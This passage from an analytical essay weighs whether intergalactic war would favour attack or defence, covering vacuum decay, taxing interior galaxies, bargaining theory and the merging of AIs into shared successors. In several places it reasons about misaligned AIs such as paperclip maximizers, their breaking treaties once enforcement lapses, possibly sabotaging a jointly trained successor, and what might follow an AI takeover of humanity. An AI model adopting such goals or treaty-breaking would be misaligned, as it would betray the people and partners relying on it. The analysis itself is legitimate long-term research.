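The defender would also keep weapons for retaliation. These would not stop the first strike, but the attacker would have to live dispersed too or lose its own Dyson spheres. Finally, the defender would hunt replicators. One surviving probe could rebuild an army, so the defender would need to notice any unexplained use of matter or energy anywhere in the galaxy and destroy the source before it grew. This seems manageable in peacetime, but doing it for a million years under bombardment is a much larger assumption,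 and Millidge doesn't estimate how many probes would get through.

These defenses have a drawback even if no attack ever comes. Minds that need fast communication between their parts work best packed close together, but that makes them easy to hit. The defender has to spread them out in advance, because a laser attack comes without warning.

### Why a paperclip maximizer might stay at home

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has reason to go to war only if it expects to gain more matter and energy than it uses, since whatever it uses could have become paperclips. Millidge argues that once all the free territory is gone, invading a neighbour would use up more than it brought in, so the AI would end with fewer paperclips than if it had converted its own galaxy and stopped. Wiblin agrees. The argument does not assume that the AI is peaceful or cares about its neighbour.

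The conclusion may be right, but neither of them calculates the energy involved, and the calculation supports the conclusion less than one might expect. Fusing the hydrogen in a hundred billion Suns would release about 10⁵⁶ joules. A bombardment of 10³⁵ watts lasting a billion years would use about 3 × 10⁵¹ joules, roughly one thirty-thousandth as much. If energy were all that mattered, a patient maximizer would attack even with a one in ten thousand chance of success.

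The possible gain is so large, then, that the energy needed for the weapons can't be what deters the attacker. For an attack not to be worthwhile, it has to be nearly certain to fail, or lead to losses much larger than the energy it uses. Deflection takes little energy, which is a reason to think an attack on an equal would be nearly certain to fail. Retaliation might cause the larger losses. If the attacker had to live dispersed because of it, and this wasted even 1 per cent of the energy it could otherwise get from its own galaxy, the loss would be about 10⁵⁴ joules, hundreds of times the energy used in the bombardment. But a cautious AI might already live dispersed because it fears its neighbours, and then it would have little more to lose by attacking.

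Millidge allows for attackers that don't care whether they gain resources. A civilization that hated its neighbour could besiege it indefinitely using a small but noticeable part of its energy. He rightly puts "irrational" in quotation marks when he describes such motives, because an AI whose goal was that nobody anywhere should make staples would have a rational reason to fight, and so might one that wanted to remove every future threat to a vault. Wiblin replies that a long war would be visible across the universe and might bring in third parties, and that an attacker with a concrete aim could probably achieve it with fewer resources by negotiating.

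The other exception is a young defender whose industry is still around stars, where a single surprise strike could cripple it. Settlers reach the border last, so the galaxies there may still be at this stage. Millidge also accepts that attack and defence are more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, or when two sides share a galaxy, and he expects short wars where both arrive at about the same time. A civilization that massed its forces at the border might be able to exploit these weaknesses.

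### Hidden projectiles, swarms and unknown physics

The defender loses its advantage if it can't see an attack coming. An attacker could hide its projectiles by chilling them, painting them black and sending their heat out backwards in a narrow beam. Millidge thinks the defender would probably still detect them, because almost nothing natural of that size moves so fast.

Physics partly supports him. At 0.9 of light speed, even thin gas can heat a projectile considerably. In a galactic disc with one atom per cubic centimetre, the front of a projectile more than a metre or so thick would absorb about 120 kilowatts per square metre and glow at around 1,200 kelvin. In the far thinner gas of the halo, it would warm to perhaps 120 kelvin. But even at 1,200 kelvin, a billion-kilogram projectile would give off only a few hundred megawatts, about as much as one power station. With a whole galaxy to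 watch, the defender would need a great many sensors close to the projectile's path to detect it.

An attacker could also use swarms. By putting 10³⁵ watts into projectiles, it could launch nearly 900 million billion-kilogram projectiles every second. At 10²⁰ joules each, deflecting them all would take the output of a little over 200 Suns, if all the laser light reached its targets. So a swarm could not exhaust the defender's energy, but it might overwhelm the sensors and lasers in one place, particularly if each projectile split into thousands of decoys and fragments. An attacker with many times the defender's industry would have a better chance still. The result favouring the defender assumes equal sides, so it shows little about unequal ones. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* argues that this assumption makes the result circular, which goes too far, since a fight between equals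 need not favour the defender.

Undiscovered physics might also change the outcome. If wormholes were possible, a small probe could carry one end of a wormhole into the defender's galaxy and let an army through, so the attacker would no longer need a long supply line. The defender could also use wormholes to bring its own forces together. Millidge leaves out such possibilities, along with espionage and attacks on computers or beliefs, though he expects mature computer security to favour the defender. This is a reasonable way to start, but it means the conclusion covers only weapons that people in 2025 could describe, and the civilizations in question would be many millions of years older than ours was then.

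### Hazards that could destroy any galaxy

Some hazards that people can already describe might defeat every defence. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists ten that might end a civilization of any size. Stone argues partly from history that attack has the advantage, since countries take centuries to build and nuclear weapons could destroy one in an hour. Stone expects attack to keep this advantage at the limits of technology, and in a footnote doubts that any defence could stop a self-replicating probe that studied the defences and redesigned itself to beat them.

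The researcher Lukas Finnveden answered the list item by item. The percentages in the table are Stone's own guesses.

| Hazard | Chance that it is real | Chance that it would end a galactic civilization | Finnveden's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | Doubts it: an advanced civilization could find and destroy their weapons in time |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% | Claims little knowledge |
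| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | The 50% is the chance that decay is possible at all; causing it is less likely |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | Claims little knowledge |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | Claims little knowledge; 50% seems high |
| Changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% | Claims little knowledge |
| Contact with other universes | 10% | 100% | Claims little knowledge |
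| Collapse of society or loss of its values | 10% | 100% | A real concern, but too broad, and it need not spread from one place to everywhere |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Best guess is that defence wins |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | Best guess is that defence wins |

On the last two, Finnveden's reason resembles Millidge's. Destroying something far away means concentrating energy on a tiny area, and the target can keep moving unpredictably. Finnveden calls this just one argument and says only that attack is less likely than not to have the advantage. Stone has since moved the same way, and in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026) leans towards defence dominance because of basic physics. Stone still gives a 20 to 70 per cent chance, depending on the day, that hazards able to destroy a galactic civilization are real.

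That leaves vacuum decay, which neither armour nor dodging would protect against. The fields that fill space may be in a "false" vacuum, a state that is stable against small disturbances but separated by an energy barrier from a state of lower energy. If a large enough bubble of the lower-energy state formed, it would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 specialists about this, and 20 answered. On average, they gave a 45.6 per cent chance that our vacuum is false and, if it is, an 18.8 per cent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Answers to the second question were split, with eleven respondents at zero and five at 90 per cent or more. The most common argument for zero, given by four of the eleven,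 was that natural processes would already have triggered decay, for instance in the heat of the early universe. Those who gave high estimates argued that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. According to *Vacuum Decay*, the forum version of the survey, the average for the second question rises to 36.3 per cent among respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own answers highly, but they are a small part of an already small sample.

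Finnveden has a good reply to the claim that whatever the laws of physics permit can be done. Those laws permit a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms, so nobody could make one.

*Destroying the universe*, an essay on the physics of vacuum decay, shows that triggering it could be far from feasible even if physics permits it. Creating the smallest bubble able to grow in the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, would take less than a kilojoule. But a great many Higgs bosons, which decay almost at once, would have to converge as a single inward-moving spherical wave, and ordinary collisions produce nothing like it. Tiny black holes might trigger vacuum decay instead, though physicists disagree about that, and making them might take an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Scientific American's *How to Avoid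 a Cosmic Catastrophe* suggests that the accelerator might fit inside the cloud of comets around the solar system. Including routes that involve quantum gravity, *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that a galaxy-scale civilization could trigger vacuum decay at about 25 per cent.

A paperclip maximizer would gain no galaxies from such an attack, because the bubble would destroy its own territory along with the defender's. The bubble could still serve as a threat, or appeal to an AI that wanted to end all suffering and did not mind dying. Only settlers already moving away from it at very nearly light speed could stay ahead of it.

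The danger of accidents is different, because it grows with the number of independent groups able to cause one. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Stone's post, offers a simple model. Suppose each of N worlds has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything, and that survivors can resettle lost worlds. The risk of losing everything in a century is then about

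$$0.1^N + 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

The chance of losing everything is lowest with six worlds, at about seven in a million, and reaches 63 per cent with a million worlds. Ord chose the numbers only for illustration, but a neighbour makes the problem worse whatever numbers are used, because any of its worlds could destroy everything and none would serve as a backup. A civilization worried about this might attack its neighbour, or try to control it, even if it did not want the neighbour's territory.

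### What would settle the question

Much of the answer for the weapons Millidge describes could be calculated, but nobody has yet done so in detail. The most useful figure would be the number of sensors needed to detect a cold projectile early enough to deflect it. A simulated war could then show whether the defence still worked after a surprise strike destroyed half its sensors, and how many replicators got through. If deflecting projectiles still took thousands of times fewer resources than launching them after such a strike, Millidge's conclusion would be much firmer, at least for two equal and established galaxies.

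Some questions about vacuum decay can also be answered. According to *Destroying the universe*, better measurements of the top quark's mass could show whether the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, implies a false vacuum, though probably not before the early 2030s. Theoretical work alone should be enough to determine whether tiny black holes trigger decay. It is harder to find out whether the Standard Model holds at the extreme energies involved, and the essay describes evidence about quantum gravity as unlikely in the near future.

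## The view that massed force could move the border

Millidge's case for the defender assumes two galaxies with roughly equal resources. At a border between two large civilizations, one galaxy might face weapons built with the resources of thousands of others. The economist Robin Hanson, who led the work on the grabby model, bases a much darker forecast on this possibility in his blog post *An Alien War Nightmare* (October 2022). He relies on economic reasoning and has no observations to support it.

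Hanson starts from the premise that the force each side can bring to a galaxy decides the fight there, however much either side owns elsewhere. If a civilization leaves each galaxy's defense to that galaxy, its border is only as strong as the border galaxies' own resources allow. A civilization that can tax its interior can send resources outward for a very long time and build up far more at the border. The weaker side may see that it would lose, and flee or surrender without a battle. The stronger side then moves on to the next galaxy. Both sides can foresee this, so both have reason to arm long before they meet.

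The argument needs five conditions to hold. Three are physical:

- The side with more force at a place usually wins there.
- Resources can travel from the interior to the border without most of them being used up on the way.
- An advance can get far enough to matter before cosmic expansion carries the remaining galaxies out of reach.

The other two are political:

- A civilization can make its interior pay for its border.
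- Civilizations cooperate better internally than they do with each other, so they tax themselves but fail to make peace.

Millidge's argument is mainly an attack on the first condition. The other four are just as open to doubt.

### What a tax could bring to the border

Hanson and colleagues expect territories of between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density they use, a territory of 1.7 million, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, would be a ball about 590 million light-years in radius, with neighbouring galaxies about 8 million light-years apart. Only 4 per cent of its galaxies would lie in the outermost layer, so each border galaxy would have about 24 others behind it. If the civilization taxed those others at 10 per cent and the full amount reached the border, the border would have 3.4 times the resources it has by itself, and would badly outmatch a neighbour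 that couldn't tax its interior.

Delivery takes a lot of energy, though. Fusing hydrogen releases about 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy. Moving a kilogram of hydrogen at half the speed of light takes about 22 times the energy released by fusing it, even before any braking. The two are equal at about 12 per cent of light speed. At 10 per cent, transport uses up roughly two-fifths of the tax, which cuts the border's advantage from 3.4 to 2.4, and a convoy from the centre takes between seven and eight billion years to arrive. A civilization that could get more energy out of matter than fusion does, perhaps by dropping it into black holes, could ship faster. Projectiles fired from the interior avoid the loss, since the energy that launches them also does the damage, but they can't hold territory.

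Commenters on Hanson's post replied that the defenders hold the local industry. If local resources decide local fights, as Hanson assumes, the side that already has mines, factories and power stations in a galaxy starts with a large advantage. Each step forward also lengthens the attacker's supply line and shortens the defender's. This reply is stronger against a raid by a few galaxies than against a force that has been accumulating for a billion years, unless the defender has been accumulating one too. Much then depends on whether the attacker can use what it captures, because taking factories intact makes it stronger as it advances, while finding only wreckage means it has to rebuild before going on.

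Distance also protects people better than territory. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg points out that someone on Mars would have months to get out of the way of a missile fired from Earth. A population that moves away survives, but it may leave its galaxy to the attacker, which is the retreat Hanson has in mind.

### How far an advance would get

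Hanson suggests that an advance at only 2 per cent of the speed of light could take all of a neighbour's territory. That would be reasonable in a static universe. In another post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he imagines grabby civilizations competing to influence the culture of the next hundred billion years, and an advance at that speed would cover 2 billion light-years in that time.

Space is expanding, however, so an advance at 2 per cent of light speed can never cover more than 2 per cent of the co-moving distance open to light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years, and Olson puts it at 16.6 billion. Two per cent of either figure is about 0.33 billion light-years, and an advance that began two billion years from now would cover only about 0.29 billion. Both distances are less than the width of even the smallest territory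 in Hanson and colleagues' range, which would be about 0.46 billion light-years across.

This calculation assumes that the advance is slow because the ships are slow. The ships might instead travel at half the speed of light, with fighting and rebuilding causing the delay. If the overall advance is still 2 per cent of light speed, the attacker takes one galaxy about every 400 million years and spends only 16 million of them travelling. Cosmic expansion lengthens the journeys but not the fighting and rebuilding, and more than 50 billion years would pass before the two took equally long. Adding up the steps over all future time gives a total depth of about 1.1 billion light-years.

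The table shows how much of a neighbour's territory each kind of advance could take, assuming that the territory is a ball and that the attackers enter from one side today as a flat front.

| Neighbour's size (galaxies) | Radius (billion light-years) | Share taken if slow ships set the pace | Share taken if fighting sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 81% | All |
| 1.7 million | 0.59 | 19% | Almost all |
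| 30 million | 1.5 | 3% | About 30% |

So Hanson's claim fails when ships are slow, though a small neighbour would still lose most of its territory. The claim holds for small and medium-sized neighbours when ships are fast and fighting is slow. If defenders surrendered without a battle, the advance could be much faster than 2 per cent.

The deeper advance has a supply problem. By the time the journeys take as long as the fighting, space will have stretched about 24-fold. Nothing now more than about 0.7 billion light-years from the front could still reach it, even at light speed. The attacker would be losing access to the interior whose resources made the advance possible, and would have to rely on what it had captured.

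The local distribution of galaxies also matters when ships are slow. Ord gives 300 million light-years as the scale above which matter starts to look evenly spread, and a ship moving at 2 per cent of light speed can barely travel that far in all of future time. An advance that began in a dense supercluster might therefore take far more galaxies than one that began at the edge of a void.

### Who would collect the tax

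Olson found that if a civilization expands faster than about 26 per cent of light speed and meets nobody, most of its final volume can never signal home. The territories that Hanson and colleagues expect are much smaller, because neighbours limit their growth. If the frontiers expand at half the speed of light, Olson's formula implies that a newly settled border colony can exchange about 71 one-way messages with the centre in the smallest territory, 26 in the mid-sized one and 9 in the largest. Central government on this scale is physically possible, but in the mid-sized territory a question and its answer take 1.2 billion years, and the centre and the border can exchange only about 13 such pairs before the end of time.

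A government that taxes its colonies also has to deal with those that refuse to pay. A commenter on *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* imagines a central government installing a governor and a garrison in each system, and asks why they would keep obeying an authority that takes generations to send replacements. The garrison would also be fighting on the colony's ground, against the colony's industry. Whatever protects a galaxy from an alien neighbour also makes it hard for its own government to coerce. So if defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a civilization can neither conquer its neighbour nor force its own interior colonies to contribute to the attempt, but if attack takes few resources, it might manage both.

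Hanson's own work contains a further tension. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* argues that a strong central government would be tempted to ban distant colonies because it couldn't control them, and that a single group that evaded the ban could undo it. On that account, civilizations spread when their governments allow expansion or lose control of it. Such civilizations seem the least likely to send a tenth of their output to a distant border for billions of years. Hanson could answer that a few well-organized expanders would be enough, since they would defeat the others. That is possible, but the nightmare would then depend on unusual civilizations.

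Smaller units could coordinate better but would gain less from taxing their interiors to strengthen the border. Ord notes that neighbouring groups of galaxies could make hundreds of round-trip exchanges before cosmic expansion separates them. A region 50 million light-years in radius would contain about a thousand galaxies, and Olson's formula gives some 330 messages between its centre and its edge. But about 40 per cent of those galaxies would be in the outermost layer, leaving only 1.5 interior galaxies for each one at the border. A 10 per cent tax on the interior would then add just 15 per cent to the border's resources, even if delivery used no resources.

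### Whether copies of one AI could do better

A misaligned AI might not need to force its interior colonies to send resources to the border. If every colony ran a copy of the same AI, and that AI valued paperclips equally wherever they were, a copy deep in the interior would gain as much from a captured galaxy as a copy at the border, so it would contribute willingly. The AI could also program its probes to contribute before they left, so the policy wouldn't depend on messages.

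This works only for some goals. If each copy wanted to raise the reading on its own internal counter, the copies would be rivals and would help at the border no more than strangers would. The copies must also keep the same goal for billions of years. Olson makes the related point that a superintelligence expanding purely to serve its home galaxy needs values to stay tightly aligned across cosmic distances. Expansion in which each galaxy settles the next for its own reasons can survive any amount of drift, but it gives nobody a reason to send resources to a distant border.

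Shared instructions wouldn't give an AI's copies shared knowledge. Copies in the interior would know to send a tenth of their output but not which stretch of border needed it. If the copies used the same methods everywhere, a neighbour that learned those methods on one stretch could share what it knew along the rest of its border. A single AI still seems better placed than a loose civilization to mass force, but how much better depends on its goal and on how well it can copy itself, and there is no evidence on either.

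### When origin makes no difference

Hanson also considers civilizations that cooperate no better within their borders than across them. In that case, a border galaxy faces as much threat from the galaxy behind it as from the alien one in front. Either fighting is common everywhere, or whatever keeps the peace between neighbours in general also keeps it between aliens.

The distances make this case more plausible than it first sounds. Hanson said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Robin Hanson* (2022), that "competition just happens if you can't coordinate to stop it". Two galaxies on opposite sides of a border might be 8 million light-years apart, and each might be a billion light-years from its own civilization's home. They could exchange about two thousand messages with each other and only about fifteen with home. After a few billion years, being neighbors might matter more to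 them than where they came from. A civilization this divided would have little to fear from massed force, since nobody could assemble that force, and it could hardly be called one side in a war.

### Where three civilizations touch

In a crowded universe, most territories would touch many others, and wherever three meet, two can combine against the third. Being stronger than each of its neighbours would therefore not be enough to keep a large civilization safe.

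Alliances can keep borders in place as well as move them. Suppose three civilizations have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and the larger force always wins. The two smaller ones together can defeat the largest. If they divide its resources in proportion to their strength, they end up with 5.4 and 3.6, and the weaker ally is left alone with a neighbour that can destroy it. The weaker ally would have done better to leave the largest civilization in place as a counterweight. The middle civilization likewise has reason to protect the smallest, because if the largest absorbed the smallest, the strengths would be 6 and 3.

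Such calculations assume that each civilization can choose an ally and stick to it. But three territories meet along a line that may be hundreds of millions of light-years long, and contact can spread along a border faster than light could carry news of it. Two civilizations might be allies at one end of the line and enemies at the other without either knowing it for a very long time. An AI whose copies all followed the same rule for choosing allies would at least avoid this inconsistency.

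### What arming would take, even without a war

A neighbour can reduce what a civilization achieves by taking its territory or, even if the border never moves, by making it spend resources on weapons. The economist McGuire describes the underlying problem for nations on Earth, where wealth attracts aggressors but also pays for defence. To stay independent, a country must make its conquest cost more than any aggressor can afford or more than the country is worth. Whether all countries can do this at once depends partly on how effective attack is compared with defence.

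A simple version of this shows what sets the size of the bill. Suppose that two equally wealthy civilizations face each other, and that the attacker can bring a fraction s of its wealth to one place. Each unit of defence stops k units of attack, and the defender must guard m places that are too far apart to help one another. The fraction of its wealth that the defender needs to spend is

$$d = \frac{m\,s}{k}$$

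If the attacker can bring a tenth of its wealth and the defender has a hundred places to guard, d is 1 per cent when k is 1,000. When k is 10, d is 100 per cent, so defence would take everything the defender has. These numbers are only illustrations, but distance can hurt the defender too. If help can't arrive in time, every place needs its own full defence, while the attacker has to be strong at only one. Two allied attackers would double the defence needed.

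To strengthen the border with a reasonable amount of energy, the interior must commit resources before it has seen an enemy and without knowing which direction one will come from. If two homes are 3 billion light-years apart and both sides start expanding today at half the speed of light, each home first sees the other just as the frontiers meet. A convoy that then left home at a tenth of light speed would never reach the border, because cosmic expansion would carry the border out of its range. A convoy travelling at half the speed of light would get there, but the trip would take 22 times the energy its fuel could yield. A civilization that believed Hanson's argument would therefore arm on every side, and would use those resources even if it turned out to be alone.

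Some of the resources used this way could be recovered. Energy used to move convoys could not, but idle weapons could be dismantled for their material once the danger had passed. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years cosmic expansion will have cut off each group of galaxies from all the others, and that most computation could take place after that. Weapons aimed at another group would then have no further use, so their material would be available for most of that computation. Lost territory, however, could not be regained. The exception is a border within a single group or cluster, where gravity holds the galaxies together and the two sides would remain within reach of each other indefinitely.

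## The view that the two sides would negotiate a division

Even a civilization strong enough to move the border might do better by accepting a deal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that deals would be the usual result. He imagined humans and an aligned superintelligence meeting aliens after both sides had reached technological maturity. He expected that destroying a rival that held many galaxies would take either side a lot of resources, and that each would get more of what it wanted through negotiation and trade than through a long war, whatever the aliens' goals were. He answered the objection that people often fight when it isn't worth it by arguing that ways of finding profitable trades are a technology like any other, and that an ambitious species would discover them.

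Most of this also applies to a misaligned AI. Soares's example of a trading partner is a race of ant-people who would happily kill humans and refrain only because a treaty backed by force protects humans. If such a treaty can restrain them, it can presumably restrain a paperclip maximizer too. But the AI would lack goodwill. Soares expects humanity's descendants to treat aliens decently even when the aliens are too weak to fight back, whereas an AI that cared only about paperclips would keep a treaty only as long as it had nothing to gain by breaking it, so a deal between two such powers would have to rest entirely on enforcement.

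The two sides might also lack the skill to bargain well. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, expresses doubt that general progress in AI will automatically bring careful reasoning about new ways to bargain. An AI with hundreds of millions of years before first contact has plenty of time to learn, but what it learns won't help if it committed early to a bargaining policy it can no longer change.

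### The range of deals that beat fighting

The standard model, which the political scientist James Fearon made well known in the 1990s, treats war as a gamble that wastes resources. Suppose that A and B dispute a region worth 100 to each of them. If they fought, A would win all of it with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each side 15. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. Every split that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both than fighting, and these splits make up the bargaining range. If the region is worth V, A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, then A's share x must satisfy

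$$pV - c_A < x < pV + c_B$$

The width of the range is the total that the two sides would lose by fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. This matters for Soares's argument because the weapons themselves might use very little energy. The billion-year bombardment in Millidge's scenario would take about one thirty-thousandth of the energy in the target galaxy. If that were each side's only loss, the range would run from 59.997 to 60.003. A deal would still be possible, but the two sides would need to know the odds of victory almost perfectly to find it. Retaliation and wrecked territory would make the range much wider.

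In this model, a border can also hold without a treaty. Suppose that B already holds the region and that A's chance of taking it is only 10 per cent. An attack is then worth 10 − 15 = −5 to A, so A leaves the border alone. With these costs, A expects to gain from attacking only if its chance exceeds 15 per cent. At 60 per cent, A can demand at least 45 of a region that belonged wholly to B, and B does better by handing over that much than by fighting. Negotiation can therefore transfer territory under threat of force, and the other civilization may lose nearly as much as it would in a war.

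If each side counts the other's losses as its own gains, no division is better for both than war. The costs of war cancel out, and both sides value a 60–40 split exactly as much as fighting. *Freeing Thucydides*, a forum essay on how AIs might end rivalry between powers on Earth, calls such goals fairly contrived. That seems right for goals picked at random, but perhaps less so for an AI trained with rewards for beating opponents.

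### Choosing one division

A range of 45 to 75 leaves 30 units to argue over. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Here that means maximizing

$$(x - 45)(75 - x)$$

which gives A 60. The match with A's chance of victory comes only from the equal costs. If war cost B 25 instead of 15, the range would stretch to 85 and Nash's rule would give A 65. A side that war would hurt more gets less, so each has a reason to harden itself against attack even if it never expects one.

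Nash derived his rule from a few conditions that a fair settlement might satisfy, but other conditions lead to other rules. The best-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the largest benefit it could have hoped for. Suppose that neither side gets anything without a deal, that A's benefit rises in proportion to its share, and that B's rises only with the square root of its share. Nash's rule then gives A about 67 percent of the total, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it about 62 percent. Two AIs that sincerely wanted a fair division could still disagree about which rule was fair, and each would have a reason to favour the one that gave it more.

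The economist Thomas Schelling observed that bargainers in this position often settle on something conspicuous, such as a river or a round number. For two expanding civilizations, an obvious choice would be the surface where their frontiers met. Both sides can locate it, and each stretch of border can adopt it without waiting to hear from the others, which matters when contact spreads along the border faster than light. The existing border must still fall inside the bargaining range. If it left A with 30 in the example, A would rather fight.

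It also competes with other obvious divisions, such as equal halves. Soares considers a human territory three times the size of its neighbour's and argues that humans probably shouldn't give up a third of their stars to make the two equal. He does not expect fairness to outweigh the value lost. The owner of the smaller territory might disagree about what is fair.

In game theory, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) try to avoid the choice in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* by studying agreements that leave both sides better off even if they disagree about what would have happened otherwise. In their example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can claim it with a navy or with a diplomatic announcement. If both announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, they go to war and each gets −10. No available settlement is worth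 more than 7 in total, so if each country expects to get its way and receive 5, no fixed division will satisfy both.

The two countries can still agree to write down their moves, reveal them together and then carry out a milder version of the result. The agreement turns a payoff of v into 0.6v + 2. Joint announcements are now worth 3.2 to each country. A country that gets its way still receives 5, and the one that backs down receives 2 instead of 0. Two navies lead to an even chance of war or joint control, worth −4 to each. (The paper's table prints −5.5, which does not fit the formula.) The same formula applies to every payoff, so each country has the same reasons to choose each move as before, and neither can end up worse off.

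The two sides must choose their moves independently, and distance would make that easier. If their galaxies are 8 million light-years apart, neither side can get a reply to a message in less than 16 million years. The agreement would still need something to make each side carry out the result. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld 2026), side payments make such agreements possible in many more randomly generated games. With an outside party willing to bet on the result, such agreements exist in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. Two civilizations could give each other galaxies as side payments, but they might have nobody outside to bet with.

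### What the two sides could trade

The discussion so far covers two sides that want the same thing and can only divide it. If their goals differ, a deal can also create value.

Suppose one AI wants paperclips and the other wants mathematical proofs. Trading metal for fuel would waste energy, because shipping matter between galaxies at half the speed of light takes far more energy than fusing it would release. The two would do better to swap whole galaxies near the border, or to use the same galaxy for different purposes. Fusing hydrogen leaves almost all of its mass as matter, which further fusion can turn into iron. The proof-seeker could take most of the energy and the paperclip maximizer most of the iron. Each might then get nearly as much from a shared galaxy as from one of its own, if each could trust the other's machines at such close quarters. Two AIs that both wanted computation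 would gain almost nothing from sharing a galaxy.

Information is much easier to send. Technologically mature civilizations would have little engineering to teach each other, but they could exchange histories, maps of other neighbours, and the results of long calculations. If both needed the same calculation, each could do half. Proofs are especially easy to trade, because checking one usually takes far less work than finding it. But information can be hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge it without seeing it and can't give it back afterwards.

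The two sides could also offer each other resources in exchange for changes in how they behave at home. Soares imagines a young species, the Fuzzies, on a planet inside the ant-people's territory. Humans who cared about the Fuzzies would offer something in exchange for their safety, since going to war over them would be wasteful. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists a similar offer from aliens among the reasons a misaligned AI might keep humans alive. Giving up one star would be a tiny loss to an AI that owns more than 10¹⁷ of them, so aliens with even a faint preference for human survival could offer enough to make up for it. However, the AI might not meet such aliens for hundreds of millions of years. It would have to spare humans, or at least store detailed records of them, long before it knew whether anyone would offer anything in return.

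### Merging into a shared successor

Two AIs that can trade well might do better by merging. Wei Dai made an early version of this proposal in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list about superintelligence, by comparing two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade have to haggle, enforce contracts and guess what the other is hiding. Companies that merge avoid this but must then monitor managers who have interests of their own. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs and giving it everything they own. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

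A decade later the blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong entry *Values handshakes*, applied the idea to two expanding powers. A human-built AI that wants paperclips meets an AI from Andromeda that wants thumbtacks, and both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Fighting would waste resources and might leave the winner too weak to face a third party. The loser might also destroy everything by triggering vacuum decay. They instead rewrite themselves as a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Compared with a treaty that divides the universe, the merger lets each resource go to the product it suits best and presents outsiders with a united front.

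Alexander's 60–40 mix and Dai's weighted average are not the same thing, though. Suppose that any piece of matter can become either one paperclip or one thumbtack. An AI that maximizes 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks will make only paperclips, because each is worth more to it. To get the mix, it could maximize a product instead:

$$P^{0.6}\,T^{0.4}$$

where P and T are the numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks. Its best choice is then to use 60 per cent of the matter for paperclips. This is a weighted form of Nash's rule, and it has the further advantage that counting thumbtacks in boxes of a hundred doesn't change the answer. With a weighted sum, the two sides would have to agree on what one thumbtack was worth in paperclips before the weights meant anything.

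Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes a similar problem. One AI succeeds only if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another only if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. A successor that maximized an equally weighted sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly easier, so the AI with the harder goal would refuse to merge. The two could instead hold a lottery and then build an AI with the winner's goal. *Freeing Thucydides* argues more generally that rational agents with mutually exclusive goals would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a damaging fight. If side A had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, but the war had a 20 per cent chance of destroying too much for either side to achieve its goal, both would do better with any lottery that gave A between a 48 and 68 per cent chance.

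Differences in belief cause more trouble. Dai's example is a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each AI. Trying a combination uses up money that would otherwise bring 2 units. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 units from trying its own. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance and expect only 1.35 units from trying it, so it would leave the safe shut and take the 2 units. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge. Civilizations that began a billion light-years apart could easily start from different assumptions about the world.

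*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) gives a solution. Its main result is that an efficient joint successor must judge how well an action serves each side by that side's own beliefs, and must give more weight over time to the side whose beliefs predict events better. Suppose the weights start at 60–40 between sides A and B. If something happens that A had given a 90 per cent chance and B a 10 per cent chance, the weights become about 93–7. Each side accepts this beforehand because it expects to be the better predictor. One of them will be wrong, and that side could lose nearly everything without any fighting.

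### Checking the successor

Dai argued that checking the successor would be fairly easy because both sides could watch it being built, which is simpler than proving what program an existing AI runs. They could also hand over their resources gradually. With a hundred equal steps, for example, a side that cheated at any one step would gain only about 1 per cent of what the other side owned.

*Freeing Thucydides* adds that two AIs could train the successor together, inspect its weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves) or keep those weights in joint custody. It also acknowledges that inspecting weights does not show how an AI will act, that one side could subtly sabotage the training, and that each method of checking must itself be checked. It argues that the two sides need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative. That standard is reasonable, but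 a merger gives away the means to retaliate, so each side would need far more confidence in a successor than in a treaty that let it keep its weapons.

Dai noticed another limit. Minds that can't merge directly might instead rewrite their own goals under the supervision of a trusted third party, but no third party is left once only two groups remain. Two civilizations with no other neighbours would be in this position.

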